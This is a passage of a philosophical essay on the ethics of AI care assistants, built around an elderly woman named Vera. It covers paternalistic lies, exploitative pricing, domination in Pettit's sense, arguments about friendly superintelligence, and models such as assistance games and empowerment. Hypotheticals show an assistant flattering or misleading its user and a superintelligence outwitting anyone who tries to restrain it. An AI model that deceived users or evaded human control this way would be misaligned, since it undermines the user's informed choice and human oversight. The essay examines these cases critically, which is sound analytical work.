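Such treatment usually wrongs Vera even if she really does want to live at home, and Goldman's conditions help to show why. Suppose that Joe, instead of grabbing Ida, shouts that the downtown train is out of service. She gets off and takes the A train, as she had wanted to all along. But Joe had time to shout the truth instead. People who can lie to someone for her own good can nearly always inform her instead, so these conditions don't justify their lies. The main exceptions involve people who can't take in the truth, perhaps because they are panicking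 or have advanced dementia.

A harder case is a lie that works better than the truth. Vera wants to stay strong but finds her exercises dull, so the assistant tells her every week that her balance has improved, whether or not it has, and she exercises more. The lie still isn't justified on Goldman's conditions, because she already knows why she should exercise and is merely bored. It could also put her at risk, since she may stop holding the banister if she thinks her balance is better than it is. But if she had asked the assistant in advance to flatter her a little, it would be hard to say that the flattery wronged her.

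Misleading her about sheltered housing is more serious, because she wants to live at home partly in the belief that she would be no less lonely anywhere else. If the assistant maintains that belief, it helps her pursue her goal but prevents her from finding out that she may no longer have good reason to. She loses something even if she would still have stayed after learning the truth, because she would then have chosen knowing what she was giving up.

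Not every influence that Vera fails to notice is like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a nudge limits someone's autonomy if it affects her choice but she would reject it, and it would stop working, if she knew about it. By this test, a pill reminder timed for breakfast, when Vera is most likely to act on it, probably wouldn't limit her autonomy, but the news about the fire probably would. Being open about a nudge may barely weaken it. George Loewenstein and colleagues found in 2014 that a default option in end-of-life care had just as strong an effect when people knew that someone had chosen it because defaults usually work.

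But developers shouldn't rely on users to complain. In experiments by Craig Fox and David Tannenbaum, people were less likely to think a nudge was manipulative when they agreed with the political agenda it served. If this is also true outside politics, people who share a system's goal are the least likely to object to how it influences them. Carroll and colleagues propose asking users how they want a system to influence them, and later whether they approve of how they have changed. They note that companies have a conflict of interest here, as Vera's vendor would.

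### Unfair deals that benefit both sides

The vendor in version C might be completely open with Vera and still charge her too much. London and Heidari describe an exploiter as someone who pursues his own or a third party's material advantage without regard to the other person's life plan. That description alone would also cover Kant's honest shopkeeper, so most of the argument has to be about fairness.

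A deal can be unfair even though both sides agree to it and gain from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) explains that the victim is better off than she would have been with no deal, but worse off than with a fair one. The difficulty is defining what makes a deal fair.

Suppose the assistant costs the vendor £40 a month to run, and Vera would pay at most £240 a month for it. The deal creates a gain, or surplus, of £200 a month, and the fee determines how they split it. At £60, the vendor gains £20 and Vera gains £180. If the vendor triples the fee to £180, it gains £140 and she gains £60.

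The desert case counts against using an equal split of the surplus as the standard for exploitation. Suppose a seller charges a lost hiker dying of thirst $1,000 for a bottle of water that is worth almost nothing to him, and she values her life at $1 million. She receives 99.9% of the surplus, so by this standard she is exploiting the seller.

Alan Wertheimer's standard is the price the goods would fetch in a competitive market where neither side could take advantage of the other's ignorance or special vulnerability. London and Heidari contrast this with a view they attribute to Ballantyne, that the worse-off party should receive the largest share of the surplus. The table applies both standards to Vera, assuming the competitive price is £60 and she is worse off than the vendor.

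| Vera's situation | Most she would pay | Fee | Vendor's gain | Vera's gain | Competitive price | Largest share to the worse-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary month | £240 | £60 | £20 | £180 | fair | fair |
| An ordinary month | £240 | £180 | £140 | £60 | unfair | unfair |
| She has broken her hip | £1,000 | £180 | £140 | £820 | unfair | fair |
| She hardly needs the assistant | £70 | £60 | £20 | £10 | fair | unfair |

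The broken-hip case is a serious problem for the rule that favours the worse-off party, which was supposed to protect people like Vera. Because she now needs the assistant badly, almost any fee leaves her with most of the surplus, and the more desperate she is, the more the rule lets the vendor charge. Defenders of the rule would have to measure her gain by something other than what she would pay. The last row is also odd, because it is hard to see how the vendor has exploited Vera if she pays the same £60 as everyone else for something she could easily do without.

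Wertheimer's standard does better here, and it resembles a distinction John Locke drew in the seventeenth century. Locke thought a merchant could justly charge more for corn in a town close to famine, provided the buyers could afford it, because that was the going rate there, but that it would be unjust to demand £5,000 for a £100 anchor from the captain of a ship in distress. By the same reasoning, the vendor may raise everyone's fee when its costs go up, but it may not raise Vera's fee because its sensors have just recorded a fall.

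Kuyumcuoğlu, in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge*, notes that the standard covers only the transaction and leaves out how well off the two parties are otherwise. Ruth Sample objects that Wertheimer never explains why a market price should be the fair one. The standard is also hard to apply, because nobody can observe the hypothetical market and the vendor may gain more than the fee. London and Heidari mention the concern that companies use people's data to improve their products without paying them. If Vera's recordings were worth £30 a month to the vendor, it would gain £50 from her at a fee of £60, and she would have no way of knowing.

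A more general objection to calling such deals wrong is that if the vendor has every right not to deal with Vera, and she is better off with an expensive assistant than with none, selling her one can't be worse than leaving her alone. Philosophers call this the non-worseness claim, and most of those who write about exploitation doubt it. It may also not apply to Vera. The vendor may be free to turn away a new customer, but Vera has relied on it for two years and has stopped making other arrangements. As London and Heidari point out, relying on a system for important things makes a person vulnerable to its failures. If the vendor may not abandon her in the week she breaks her hip, it can't defend the tripled fee by saying that it was free to do so.

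Benjamin Ferguson thinks exploitation also depends on the exploiter's beliefs. On his account, one party exploits another if he gains unfairly from her and believes, or ought to believe, that his gains wrong her. This would excuse a vendor that overcharged Vera through an honest mistake. If a program set the fee, the vendor's staff might have no beliefs about Vera's bill. But a company that lets a program raise prices after a fall ought to know how that affects its customers, so Ferguson's account could still count it as an exploiter.

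### Whether unfairness violates Condition 1

London and Heidari include no prices or shares in their formulas. They bring unfair deals under Condition 1 through the capability for affiliation. They argue that treating someone as an equal includes dealing fairly with her, so an unfair deal leaves her below the basic minimum.

This doesn't work for deals that people freely accept. Condition 1 requires only that a person who had an option meeting every basic minimum still has one afterwards, and London and Heidari themselves say that an exploitative offer may simply add an option. If Vera could live decently before the vendor made its offer, she can refuse it and live as before, so Condition 1 still holds. If she had no decent option, like the hiker without water, Condition 1 doesn't apply, and London and Heidari require only that nobody further reduce her access to basic capabilities. An overpriced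 bottle of water doesn't reduce it, since she can still turn it down, so the model permits the deal in both cases.

They could say that receiving an unfair offer pushes someone below the minimum for affiliation, even if she rejects it. But they regard violations of Condition 1 as serious wrongs, which Nussbaum would class as violations of human rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of one rich person buying another's yacht for an unfairly low price. The seller may have a complaint, but not that the buyer has violated his human rights.

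Condition 2 forbids the vendor to triple Vera's fee if paying the extra £120 a month means giving up something she values. But for the same reason, it would forbid an increase that only covered the vendor's higher costs. It would also permit the vendor to charge £180 a month from the first day, because at that point the offer takes nothing away from her.

The appeal to affiliation is more plausible when unfair terms are everywhere. Some philosophers think that whole systems can be exploitative, as well as single deals. If every assistant, care home and landlord available to Vera charged as much as her desperation would make her accept, she might be unable to live anywhere that others treated her as an equal. In that case, none of her options would meet every minimum, even if no single vendor had caused this.

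## Domination by a helper who means well

In version D of Vera's case, nobody threatens her, lies to her or overcharges her, but the vendor can change or withdraw the assistant whenever it likes. Suppose it never does either, and she lives happily in her flat until she is 93. The vendor's power has made no difference to what she did or what happened to her. Some philosophers think the vendor still dominated her for fifteen years, while others think it took nothing from her.

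### Steering someone and being able to interfere

For London and Heidari, a dominator has enough control over someone's information or circumstances to get her to make whatever choice he wants, whether or not it fits her values. Unlike an exploiter, he doesn't have to be after money. In their example, someone controls what a social media platform shows its users and spreads misinformation during a political campaign, perhaps only to promote an ideology. London and Heidari care less about who profits than about whether he has a legitimate claim to that influence.

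They call domination the opposite of assistance, because someone who assists Vera wants her plans to succeed, whereas a dominator uses her to advance his own. They also treat unjustified paternalism as a kind of domination. By this standard, Vera's son dominates her when he fills her flat with sensors she hates, because even though he loves her, he makes her live by his values instead of hers.

It isn't clear whether a dominator has to use his power. By London and Heidari's definition, if a dominator wants another person to make a certain choice, she makes it. Someone could meet this definition without ever wanting her to make a particular choice. But they also write that he uses his powers to shape her conduct, and that she ends up doing what is best by someone else's values. This second description fits better with the contrast they draw between domination and assistance. In version D,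 Vera stays at home because that is best by her own values, so on this reading the vendor doesn't dominate her.

Philip Pettit is the best-known defender of the other account, on which having the power is enough for domination. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he traces this account to ancient Rome, where a slave depended on the will of a *dominus*, or master. A kind master might let his slave do as he pleased, but the slave would still be acting with his master's permission. The law protected free citizens in choosing as they wished, whatever anyone else wanted. Philosophers call this tradition republican, after the Roman republic.

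According to Pettit, someone interferes in a choice if he removes an option, replaces it with a different one (for example, by attaching a penalty), misrepresents it, or credibly threatens to do any of these. He dominates the chooser if he has the power to interfere more or less at will, whether or not he uses it. In Pettit's example, an employer could fire an employee for speaking out about politics, so she can say what she likes at election time only because her employer is willing to let her.

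This requires less power than London and Heidari's definition does. The vendor can switch off the assistant and so spoil Vera's option of living at home, but it may not be able to make her do what it wants. It might hope she will buy a more expensive model, and she might move in with her son instead.

Pettit considers domination clearly objectionable only when it affects the basic liberties, the choices that people in a given society need to flourish. His list includes managing one's own affairs, communicating with others and moving house. The vendor's power over the assistant would hardly matter if the assistant only chose Vera's music, but she relies on it for food, phone calls and her ability to stay in her flat.

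The table applies both accounts to the four versions. It keeps to the original story, so nobody in A, B or C has unchecked power over Vera.

| Version | Does anyone steer her regardless of her values? (London and Heidari) | Does anyone have power over her that she doesn't control? (Pettit) |
|---|---|---|
| A: for her sake | no | no |
| B: for her son's peace of mind | no, unless he starts to steer her | no |
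| C: for the fee | no, unless the vendor starts to steer her | no |
| D: for her sake, but the vendor can change or withdraw the system | no, as long as the vendor doesn't use its power to steer her | yes |

In versions B and C, the son and the vendor have motives to steer Vera, but a motive isn't enough for domination on either account. The accounts differ only on version D, where the helper means well but has too much power. Many real products would combine C and D, because their makers profit from continued use and can update them remotely.

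### From tracking interests to control

Pettit has changed his mind about what makes a power dominating. In *Republicanism* (1997), he held that a power is dominating only if it is arbitrary. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) quotes his definition, under which interference is arbitrary when the person interfering is not forced to track the interests of those affected, as they themselves judge them. This requirement explained how a democratic state can tax its citizens and punish crimes without being their master.

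The word "forces" separates this requirement from the tracking test, which a helper can pass out of kindness alone. In version D, the vendor might pass that test in every situation anyone could think of, and so give her something like the robust care that Pettit values elsewhere. Its power would still be arbitrary, because nothing forces it to follow her interests.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, quotes Pettit's 2012 definition, on which interference dominates someone when it is "uncontrolled by the person on the receiving end". Suppose a committee of retired nurses supervises the vendor and makes it do whatever serves Vera's interests as she sees them. The nurses are conscientious and never get it wrong, but Vera didn't choose them and can't appeal against their decisions. The vendor is now obliged to track her interests, so its power doesn't seem arbitrary by the 1997 definition,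 but by the 2012 definition the vendor and the committee together still dominate her.

The change is smaller than this example suggests, since the 1997 book also said that people must be able to contest decisions that don't reflect their interests. But it does make domination easier to recognise. We can tell whether the vendor dominates Vera by finding out what happens when she objects, without settling what is good for her. Pettit now uses "arbitrary" to mean roughly "unchecked", and he insists that this is a description, not a criticism, so the vendor can have arbitrary power and use it very well.

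Pettit uses what he calls the eyeball test to decide how much protection from others is enough. People should be able to look each other in the eye without having good reason to be afraid or deferential because of anyone's power to interfere. They don't need protection against every trivial penalty, and social pressure is sometimes enough to restrain the powerful. Suppose the assistant orders Vera the wrong pills, and she thinks of complaining to a newspaper. If she has good reason to keep quiet in case the vendor drops her, her protection fails the test.

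Sparrow takes the test to show whether people feel dominated, and he assumes that their feelings are usually accurate. Pettit's 2026 version is about what they have reason to feel. He points out that a timid person may fear someone who has no power over her, and that a brave one may defy someone who does. His version suits Vera's case better. She has never met anyone from the vendor, and she may feel secure because the assistant has a friendly voice and she hasn't read the contract.

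### A friendly superintelligence

Sparrow applies Pettit's account to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if we were lucky, such machines might keep us as pets. Many people who worry about superintelligence hope to make it friendly, so that it goes on looking after human interests. Sparrow argues that this wouldn't be good enough. Luck sets out his argument in numbered steps, which in condensed form are:

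1. We should want to be free.
2. If we should want to be free, we shouldn't want anything to dominate us.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in our choices dominates us.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in our choices.
5. So we shouldn't want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Most of Sparrow's paper defends step 4. One objection is that a friendly machine would interfere only when that was in our interests. He answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, because people are free only if they could resist him. A more modest machine might ask us what we wanted and then do it, as a civil service does for a government. Sparrow thinks this would help only if we could also stop the machine when it didn't do what we asked. Citizens can ultimately overthrow their government, but people who worry about superintelligence generally assume that it could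 outwit anyone who tried to restrain it.

Designers might instead try to guarantee that the machine never wants to harm us. Sparrow replies that we would still depend on its wishes, because it could harm us if it wanted to. We would be free only if it were unable to act against our interests, presumably because its design made it impossible for it to want to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and he isn't sure that a machine limited in this way would be a genuine agent. He also warns that its fixed idea of our interests might come to differ from our own.

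Sparrow's argument is least convincing where it distinguishes a machine that merely never wants to harm us from one that is incapable of wanting to. He thinks the first would dominate us because it could harm us if it wanted to, and he suggests the second would leave us free. But the second could also harm us if it wanted to. If making a machine incapable of wanting to harm us does remove the domination, the most ambitious work on friendly AI could solve Sparrow's problem; otherwise, only limits on the machine's power could.

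Luck replies by putting God in place of the superintelligence. He borrows the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. Everything Sparrow says about the machine then seems to apply to God. God would interfere only for good reasons, but we couldn't control that interference, overthrow God or look God in the eye as an equal. God can't want to do wrong, yet few believers conclude that God isn't an agent. So anyone whom Sparrow convinces should also hope that God doesn't exist.

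Some atheists would be happy to accept that. Luck suggests that others reject step 1 and want to be "optimally" free instead of as free as possible. He imagines that humanity uses a friendly superintelligence to become rich and decadent, and then decides to wipe out alien civilisations before they can become a threat. The machine lets this happen if it can never act against our interests, but stops us if it can. Luck thinks the second future is better, even though the machine dominates us in it.

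His other example is parenthood. He cites Anca Gheaus's argument that parents should dominate their children as little as possible, but that removing parents' power altogether would deprive children of adequate care and intimacy. Luck would want someone to stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not from scolding a child a little too harshly, because interference has to do enough good to justify the loss of freedom.

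Luck and Sparrow disagree less than their titles suggest. Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would make us less free, and argues only that the loss might be worth it. Sparrow allows that there might be times when we should agree to become a machine's pets, as long as we see that prospect as a threat and not a promise.

Luck's examples don't do much to defend the vendor in version D. The machine in his story protects the aliens from us, but Vera endangers nobody by living in her flat. She is also an adult, and Luck says explicitly that he isn't arguing for treating adults like children. His defence also works only for a dominator that is reliably good, and he isn't confident that even a friendly superintelligence would be. A company's managers or owners can change quickly. If the vendor should keep some of its power, the reason must be more ordinary, such as the need to fix a security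 fault before Vera has time to read about it.

### Whether unused power takes anything away

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argue that a person's freedom depends on how likely others are to prevent her from doing things, rather than on whether they could. Suppose the vendor has a 2% chance each year of withdrawing or spoiling the system, independent of other years. Over fifteen years, the chance that it does so at least once is 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or about 26%. If the yearly chance were 0.1%, the total would be about 1.5%. Vera would be considerably freer in the second case on Carter and Kramer's view, but on Pettit's view the vendor would have the same power over her in both.

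The probability view can also explain why people flatter those they depend on. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.1% if Vera keeps quiet and 20% if she criticises the vendor in a newspaper. She keeps quiet, so her risk stays low. But she is much less free to live at home with the assistant while saying what she thinks of the company. Carter and Kramer can count that as a loss of freedom without saying that unused power is bad in itself.

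Pettit agrees that Vera should worry more about interference when it is more likely, but he thinks she has a separate reason for concern however unlikely it is. He distinguishes between it being possible *that* something bad happens to a person and it being possible *for* someone to do it to her. If there is a 0.1% chance that the vendor will withdraw the assistant this year, and the same chance that a flood will destroy its servers, Vera is equally likely to lose her help either way. But the vendor can choose whether to withdraw the assistant, so she lives at home by the vendor's permission.

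A critic can accept this difference and still ask why it is worse for Vera. It may not be, if nobody ever uses the power and she never changes her behaviour because of it. But the vendor, unlike a flood, could choose to give up its power, so Vera can reasonably ask it why it should keep a power it says it doesn't intend to use. She has a complaint in version D that she doesn't have in version A, even if her life goes equally well in both.

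This needn't mean that the vendor has wronged Vera. Pettit thinks people can have a complaint about domination even when nobody is to blame for it, and that they should then take the complaint to whoever can put things right, often the state. A well-meaning vendor may have copied its contract from the rest of the industry. It would be more clearly at fault if Vera asked for reasonable protection and it refused without good reason.

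Thomas Simpson and Niko Kolodny think Pettit's account makes freedom impossible. They object, as Pettit reports it, that other people could always band together and interfere with someone. Twenty of Vera's neighbours, for example, could force her out of her flat. If the ability to interfere is enough for domination, the neighbours already dominate her, and so does every other group strong enough to interfere with her.

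Pettit answers that the neighbours might become an agent with power over her, but they aren't one yet. To dominate someone, a group has to know what it can do. In his example, someone walks into a café full of hostile racists. They dominate the newcomer if each knows that the others would back him up in taunting the newcomer or telling him to leave. If they are just as hostile but don't know this about each other, domination is only a possibility.

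This keeps the account from implying that everyone dominates everyone, but it oddly implies that the newcomer becomes less free the moment the customers discover that they agree, even if none of them speaks to him. Kolodny objects that their ignorance hardly counts as an external constraint on them and probably wouldn't last. Version D doesn't depend on this dispute, because the vendor is already an organised company, knows that it can switch the assistant off, and needs no help to do so.

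Kolodny also has a rival explanation of what is wrong with having a master. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that the real complaint is about inferiority, or what he calls subordination. According to Pettit, Kolodny thinks one person can be subordinate to another by being under his power, by having less power than he does over other people, or by getting less respect for no good reason. The difference in power also has to show in how they relate, as when the stronger person uses or welcomes his power, or the weaker one submits to it out of fear or gratitude. The inequality matters less if it is brief, limited or easy to escape.

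On this view, version D may give Vera nothing to complain about. Kolodny thinks only individual people can be someone's superiors, so Vera can't be subordinate to a company. She might be subordinate to its managers, but Kolodny requires a genuine relationship, and they have probably never heard of her. It would be different if the vendor gave her a personal adviser whom she took care to please.

Pettit tests Kolodny's view on Torvald and Nora, the married couple in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. On that view, if Torvald had complete goodwill towards Nora and regretted the power the law gives him over her, her subordination would be over, even though he could still take charge of her life tomorrow. Pettit adds that Nora could also end it by refusing to submit, so she would be partly to blame if she didn't.

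The example counts strongly in favour of Pettit's account. Kolodny wants the state to protect spouses and employees, but if inferiority were the whole problem, a regretful enough husband could solve Nora's problem without any change in the law. Kolodny's account seems better at explaining why it hurts to have to be grateful, while Pettit's seems better at explaining why Vera needs more than a grateful relationship with a kind vendor.

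### What would remove the vendor's power

A promise never to misuse the system wouldn't change version D, because the vendor could break it at will. Vera needs something she can enforce, but she doesn't have to stop relying on the vendor. Pettit avoids describing freedom as "independence" because the word suggests self-sufficiency, and he means only not depending on another's will.

Research on disability supports the same distinction. Jang, Carrington and Begel (2026), in *From Autonomy to Sovereignty*, analysed 90 papers about technology in disabled people's social lives, published between 2011 and 2025. They found that similar arrangements could feel empowering or oppressive depending on who set the terms, and they conclude that relying on others becomes coercive when others set them, for example when insurers decide which communication aids a child may have. Under the definitions used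 earlier, this isn't always coercion, because it doesn't require a threat. It is closer to domination in Pettit's sense.

Independence can be imposed on people too. In one study that Jang and colleagues discuss, smartwatches meant to help children manage by themselves reduced their parents' involvement, even when the children preferred to do things together. A device that Vera had to maintain herself might free her from the vendor, but it would be no improvement if she would rather have someone look after it. Jang and colleagues therefore propose judging technology by whether its users can choose when to rely on others, and on what terms. Their evidence comes from published English-language papers, mostly about people's experiences, so it can't show how common these problems are.

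Pettit's discussion of how citizens can control a state suggests some remedies. He distinguishes a state's power to confine people within its borders, to single some of them out, and to choose the rules for everyone. A vendor can have a version of each power.

The vendor confines Vera if she can't leave without losing her prescriptions, contacts and routines. It could let her take these in a form that other assistants can read. Jang and colleagues also recommend building assistive technology from separate parts that users control and can combine with other products. They cite people who use one communication aid for swimming, a wearable one for getting around and a desktop computer for longer messages. If Vera's reminders, shopping and phone calls worked separately, the vendor could withdraw one without putting her whole life at home at risk, and she could replace that one with a rival's.

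Being able to leave helps Vera less if every vendor reserves the same powers, since she would only exchange one master for another. She also has to notice a problem before she can decide to leave. If an update made the assistant stop mentioning sheltered flats, she might never find out, and misrepresenting someone's options is interference on Pettit's account.

If the vendor cuts Vera off for complaining to the newspaper, it singles her out. To prevent this, it could publish rules that apply to all its customers, give her notice and reasons, and let her appeal to someone outside the company who can reverse its decision. Her service should continue during the appeal, because winning after three months without food deliveries may be too late. An internal complaints department wouldn't be enough. Sparrow argues that governments must be answerable to people who can check them, as well as willing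 to listen, and the same applies to the vendor.

Even if the vendor treats everyone alike, it can change the system for all of them. A veto over changes to her own assistant would give Vera the most control, but if it covered security updates, it might leave her with a device that burglars could use to find out when she was in hospital. A more sensible rule would let the vendor fix faults at once but require it to get her consent before changing what the assistant recommends, records or tells her son.

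Some decisions can't be left to each user, such as whether to keep an expensive telephone service running. The vendor could let its customers vote, but with 10,000 customers, Vera's vote would almost never decide the result, so it is hard to say she would control it. Pettit faces the same difficulty with citizens and the state. He answers it with a "tough-luck test", under which citizens should share control on equal terms in a system good enough that those who lose have reason to attribute a decision to bad luck rather than to hostility or indifference towards them.

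Suppose the customers vote to close the telephone service because most of them never use it. Vera could regard this as bad luck if she had a fair chance to argue for keeping it and the rules protected people who depended on it. She would have less reason to see it that way if the vendor had chosen the options and written the only description of them. A minority of frail customers might also lose every vote to a healthier majority. So a vote would need guarantees that the majority couldn't remove, such as a year's notice and help finding a replacement.

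The vendor could go further and put the whole system on a computer in Vera's flat that the vendor couldn't access. The vendor then couldn't change the assistant or switch it off, but also couldn't repair it remotely, and whoever came to maintain the computer might gain some of the same power. Under any arrangement, the vendor could still go bankrupt. Vera would then lose the assistant, but on Pettit's account this would be a misfortune and not domination, because nobody would have decided to take it from her.

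Most of these protections need a law or regulator behind them, and Kolodny asks how anything strong enough to control a powerful body could avoid dominating everyone else. Pettit replies that citizens check their government through fixed procedures, such as elections and court cases, which give them no joint plan for persecuting anyone. Similarly, the rules of the road let drivers avoid collisions together but don't enable them to attack cyclists together. This reply works better for voters than for a regulator, because a regulator is a single organisation that can make new plans, including one to stop protecting people like Vera. She would be more secure if she could also take the vendor to court herself.

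## How AI research models assistance

Laws and contracts can limit what the vendor does with Vera's assistant, but an engineer can't learn from them what the assistant should do when Vera gets up in the morning. AI researchers have their own models for that, and most of these models start from the person's goal.

### When the person sets the goal

*Helping People Through Space and Time* (Newman, Aronson and colleagues, 2022) reviews over 200 papers on assistive robots. It treats an assistant as a robot that chooses its own actions but lets its user choose the goal. A white cane is not an assistant in this sense because it doesn't choose its actions. In the paper's notation, the user, the robot and the surroundings each have a state. The user picks a goal g, and the user and robot then act until they reach a combined state in which g is true. If the goal is for the user to eat her dinner,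 the robot might shine a light on the next morsel, guide her hand or feed her.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Assistance Without Interruption*, apply a strict version of this idea. Their robot has to treat the human's plan as fixed and must never interrupt it. While someone cuts up a tomato, for example, it decides whether and when to bring her the knife. They score the robot partly by the number of steps it saves:

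steps saved = steps without the robot − steps with it

If a meal takes Vera 20 steps alone and 15 with the robot, the score is 5. The score rises with every step saved, so a robot that took over the chopping would score well even if chopping was the part she enjoyed.

London and Heidari object that Newman's account allows trivial goals and any means. They also think it is too narrow, because it applies most directly to robots, whereas an AI system might help by phoning a human service provider.

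The objection about means is the strongest. Newman and colleagues write that preserving the user's autonomy is "paramount", but nothing in their notation represents it. If Vera's goal is to live at home, a robot that locks her in has achieved that goal. One could reply that her real goal is to live at home and come and go as she likes. But then she would have to list in advance everything she doesn't want the robot to do, which nobody can do.

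The complaint about trivial goals is less convincing, since someone who passes Vera a pencil has assisted her in the ordinary sense. Newman and colleagues also say they aren't trying to separate assistive systems from others, because almost every robot helps somebody. They offer a perspective for comparing designs, but their abstract also calls it a definition, so the misunderstanding is partly their fault. As for narrowness, they do define a robot as having a body, but their notation doesn't need one, since phoning a plumber is also an action that changes the state of the surroundings.

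Their account also specifies whose goals the system serves, which London and Heidari's formulas do not. A "target of assistance" is someone whose goals the robot supports, and an "interactant" is anyone else it deals with. If a teacher has a robot take half of her class, she may be the target and the children only interactants, so whether they like the robot isn't a direct concern. In version A of Vera's case, Vera is the target. In version B, her son is a target, and Vera could be only an interactant in her own kitchen. In version C, the vendor could be a target, since a target needn't be present.

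These labels distinguish the versions only if someone applies them honestly. A vendor could list Vera as the only target while training the assistant to protect the vendor's fee. Newman and colleagues accept that conflicts between targets raise ethical problems, especially when one target has more power than another, and that these problems have no general technical solution.

Wilson, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Developing Computational Models of Social Assistance to Guide Socially Assistive Robots*, hypothesised that a shared goal helps to build an alliance between a robot and its user like the one between a therapist and a client. In their example, a robot is meant to help a patient sort her morning pills, and she puts them in the afternoon slots. If her plan is acceptable, the robot may adopt it. Otherwise it tells her about the difference. This is sensible, but someone other than the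 patient may have decided which plans are acceptable, and the model doesn't record who decided or why.

### When the machine has to learn the goal

People often state their goals badly. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and got it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use his story to argue that a machine should work out what someone wants from what she does. Researchers now usually call their model an assistance game. It has two players, a human H and a robot R, and these main parts:

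- a set of states S that the world can be in;
- a set of actions for each player, Aᴴ and Aᴿ;
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), which give the chance of each next state after both players act;
- a reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on a number or list of numbers θ that only the human knows.

The game also includes probabilities for the starting state and θ, and a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less. In each round both players see the state, choose an action and receive the same reward. The robot then sees what the human did and updates its beliefs about θ.

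In the paper's example, the human wants office supplies, and θ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much she values paperclips relative to staples. A batch of p paperclips and q staples is worth θp + (1 − θ)q to her. She goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

At first the robot considers every value of θ equally likely, so its average estimate is 1/2. Suppose the user then makes two staples, and the robot knows she does this only when θ is below 1/3. The remaining values run from 0 to 1/3, and their average is 1/6. The robot does best by acting as though θ were 1/6.

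| What the robot makes | Expected value before she acts (θ = 1/2) | Expected value after she makes two staples (θ = 1/6) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 staples | 45 | 75 |
| 50 of each | 50 | 50 |
| 90 paperclips | 45 | 15 |

Her choice of two staples has changed the robot's best action from 50 of each to 90 staples.

She can also use her move to teach the robot. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Making two staples would be worth 1.02 to her, and making one of each would be worth 1. But two staples could lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her, whereas 50 of each would be worth 50. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that when both players choose well, she makes one of each, giving up 0.02 on her own move to gain 4.1 from the robot's.

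The robot's only objective is the human's reward, so a shared goal is part of the game's definition and not something a designer could check afterwards. But the robot doesn't adopt the human's desires, so if it learns that Vera wants coffee, it shouldn't start wanting coffee itself.

This makes the game a good description of version A, and it handles some changes of circumstance well. If Vera's best friend moves into sheltered housing, the state has changed, and moving may now give Vera a higher reward under the same θ. An assistant that played the game well would then help her move. But the game doesn't represent the son's peace of mind or the vendor's fee, so it can't describe versions B and C. If the fee were added to R, R would no longer be Vera's reward. Making the vendor player H would produce a game about assisting the vendor, with Vera as part of the environment. The game can't describe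 version D either, because nobody outside it can change the robot.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues knew of economists' models of employment, in which the employee has interests of their own. In AI, they write, the conflict comes entirely from the machine's not knowing the right reward, because if people could describe that reward they could program it in. That is true of people who want the machine to serve its user. But the vendor in version C might know exactly what Vera wants and still train the assistant to earn the fee, so the economists' model fits the vendor even if it doesn't fit the machine.

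A later version of the model comes closer to including the vendor. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) lets several people share one robot and analyses a case in which the robot maximises the sum of their rewards. Suppose staying at home is worth 5 to Vera and moving is worth 8, while the vendor gets 10 if she stays and nothing if she moves. The totals are 15 for staying and 8 for moving, so the robot tries to keep her at home. The fee now appears in the model, but it counts in the same way as Vera's wishes, so the model gives no reason to object to it. Fickinger and colleagues add that people in these games may have an incentive to mislead the robot about what they want, as the vendor would if it could gain by exaggerating.

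Much of the other work tries to make assistance games easier to solve. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a much faster method that also drops the assumption that the human is rational. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives strategies that a robot can compute while it is working. These strategies give an exact solution if one time step is enough to settle the robot's uncertainty, as when a gesture shows which of two cups someone wants. These methods help a robot discover a person's goal and act on it, but they don't change the robot's own reasons for acting from those in the 2016 paper.

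*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) raises the more basic objection that an assistance game assumes the person has a true reward function and the machine can identify it. But people's goals change, and the same behaviour can fit several goals. If Vera stays in every evening, she may love her flat or be afraid of the stairs.

### Helping without knowing the goal

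One alternative is to give the person more influence over what happens, whatever she wants. Researchers measure this influence by "empowerment", which a 2005 paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined for a single agent. If A is what the person does and S′ is the state that results, her empowerment is

E = max I(A; S′)

I(A; S′) is the mutual information between the person's action and its result, which is how much knowing her action reduces uncertainty about the result, measured in bits. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions. Engineers call this maximum a channel capacity, because the same formula gives the most information a telephone line can carry. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, point out that when each action has only one possible result, empowerment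 is log₂ of the number of different histories she can bring about.

Suppose Vera can choose to live at home, in sheltered housing or with her son. Her empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If her son takes her off the waiting list for sheltered housing, it falls to log₂ 2, or 1 bit. An assistant that maximised her empowerment would try to prevent this without knowing where she wanted to live. It would try just as hard to keep her son's spare room available, although she would never choose it, because losing that option would also reduce her empowerment by 0.58 bits.

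In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models that help people write code. Such assistants often suggest a long block of code that starts well but later relies on a wrong guess about what the programmer wants. The researchers therefore trained their assistant to write the predictable parts and stop before the programmer has a real decision to make.

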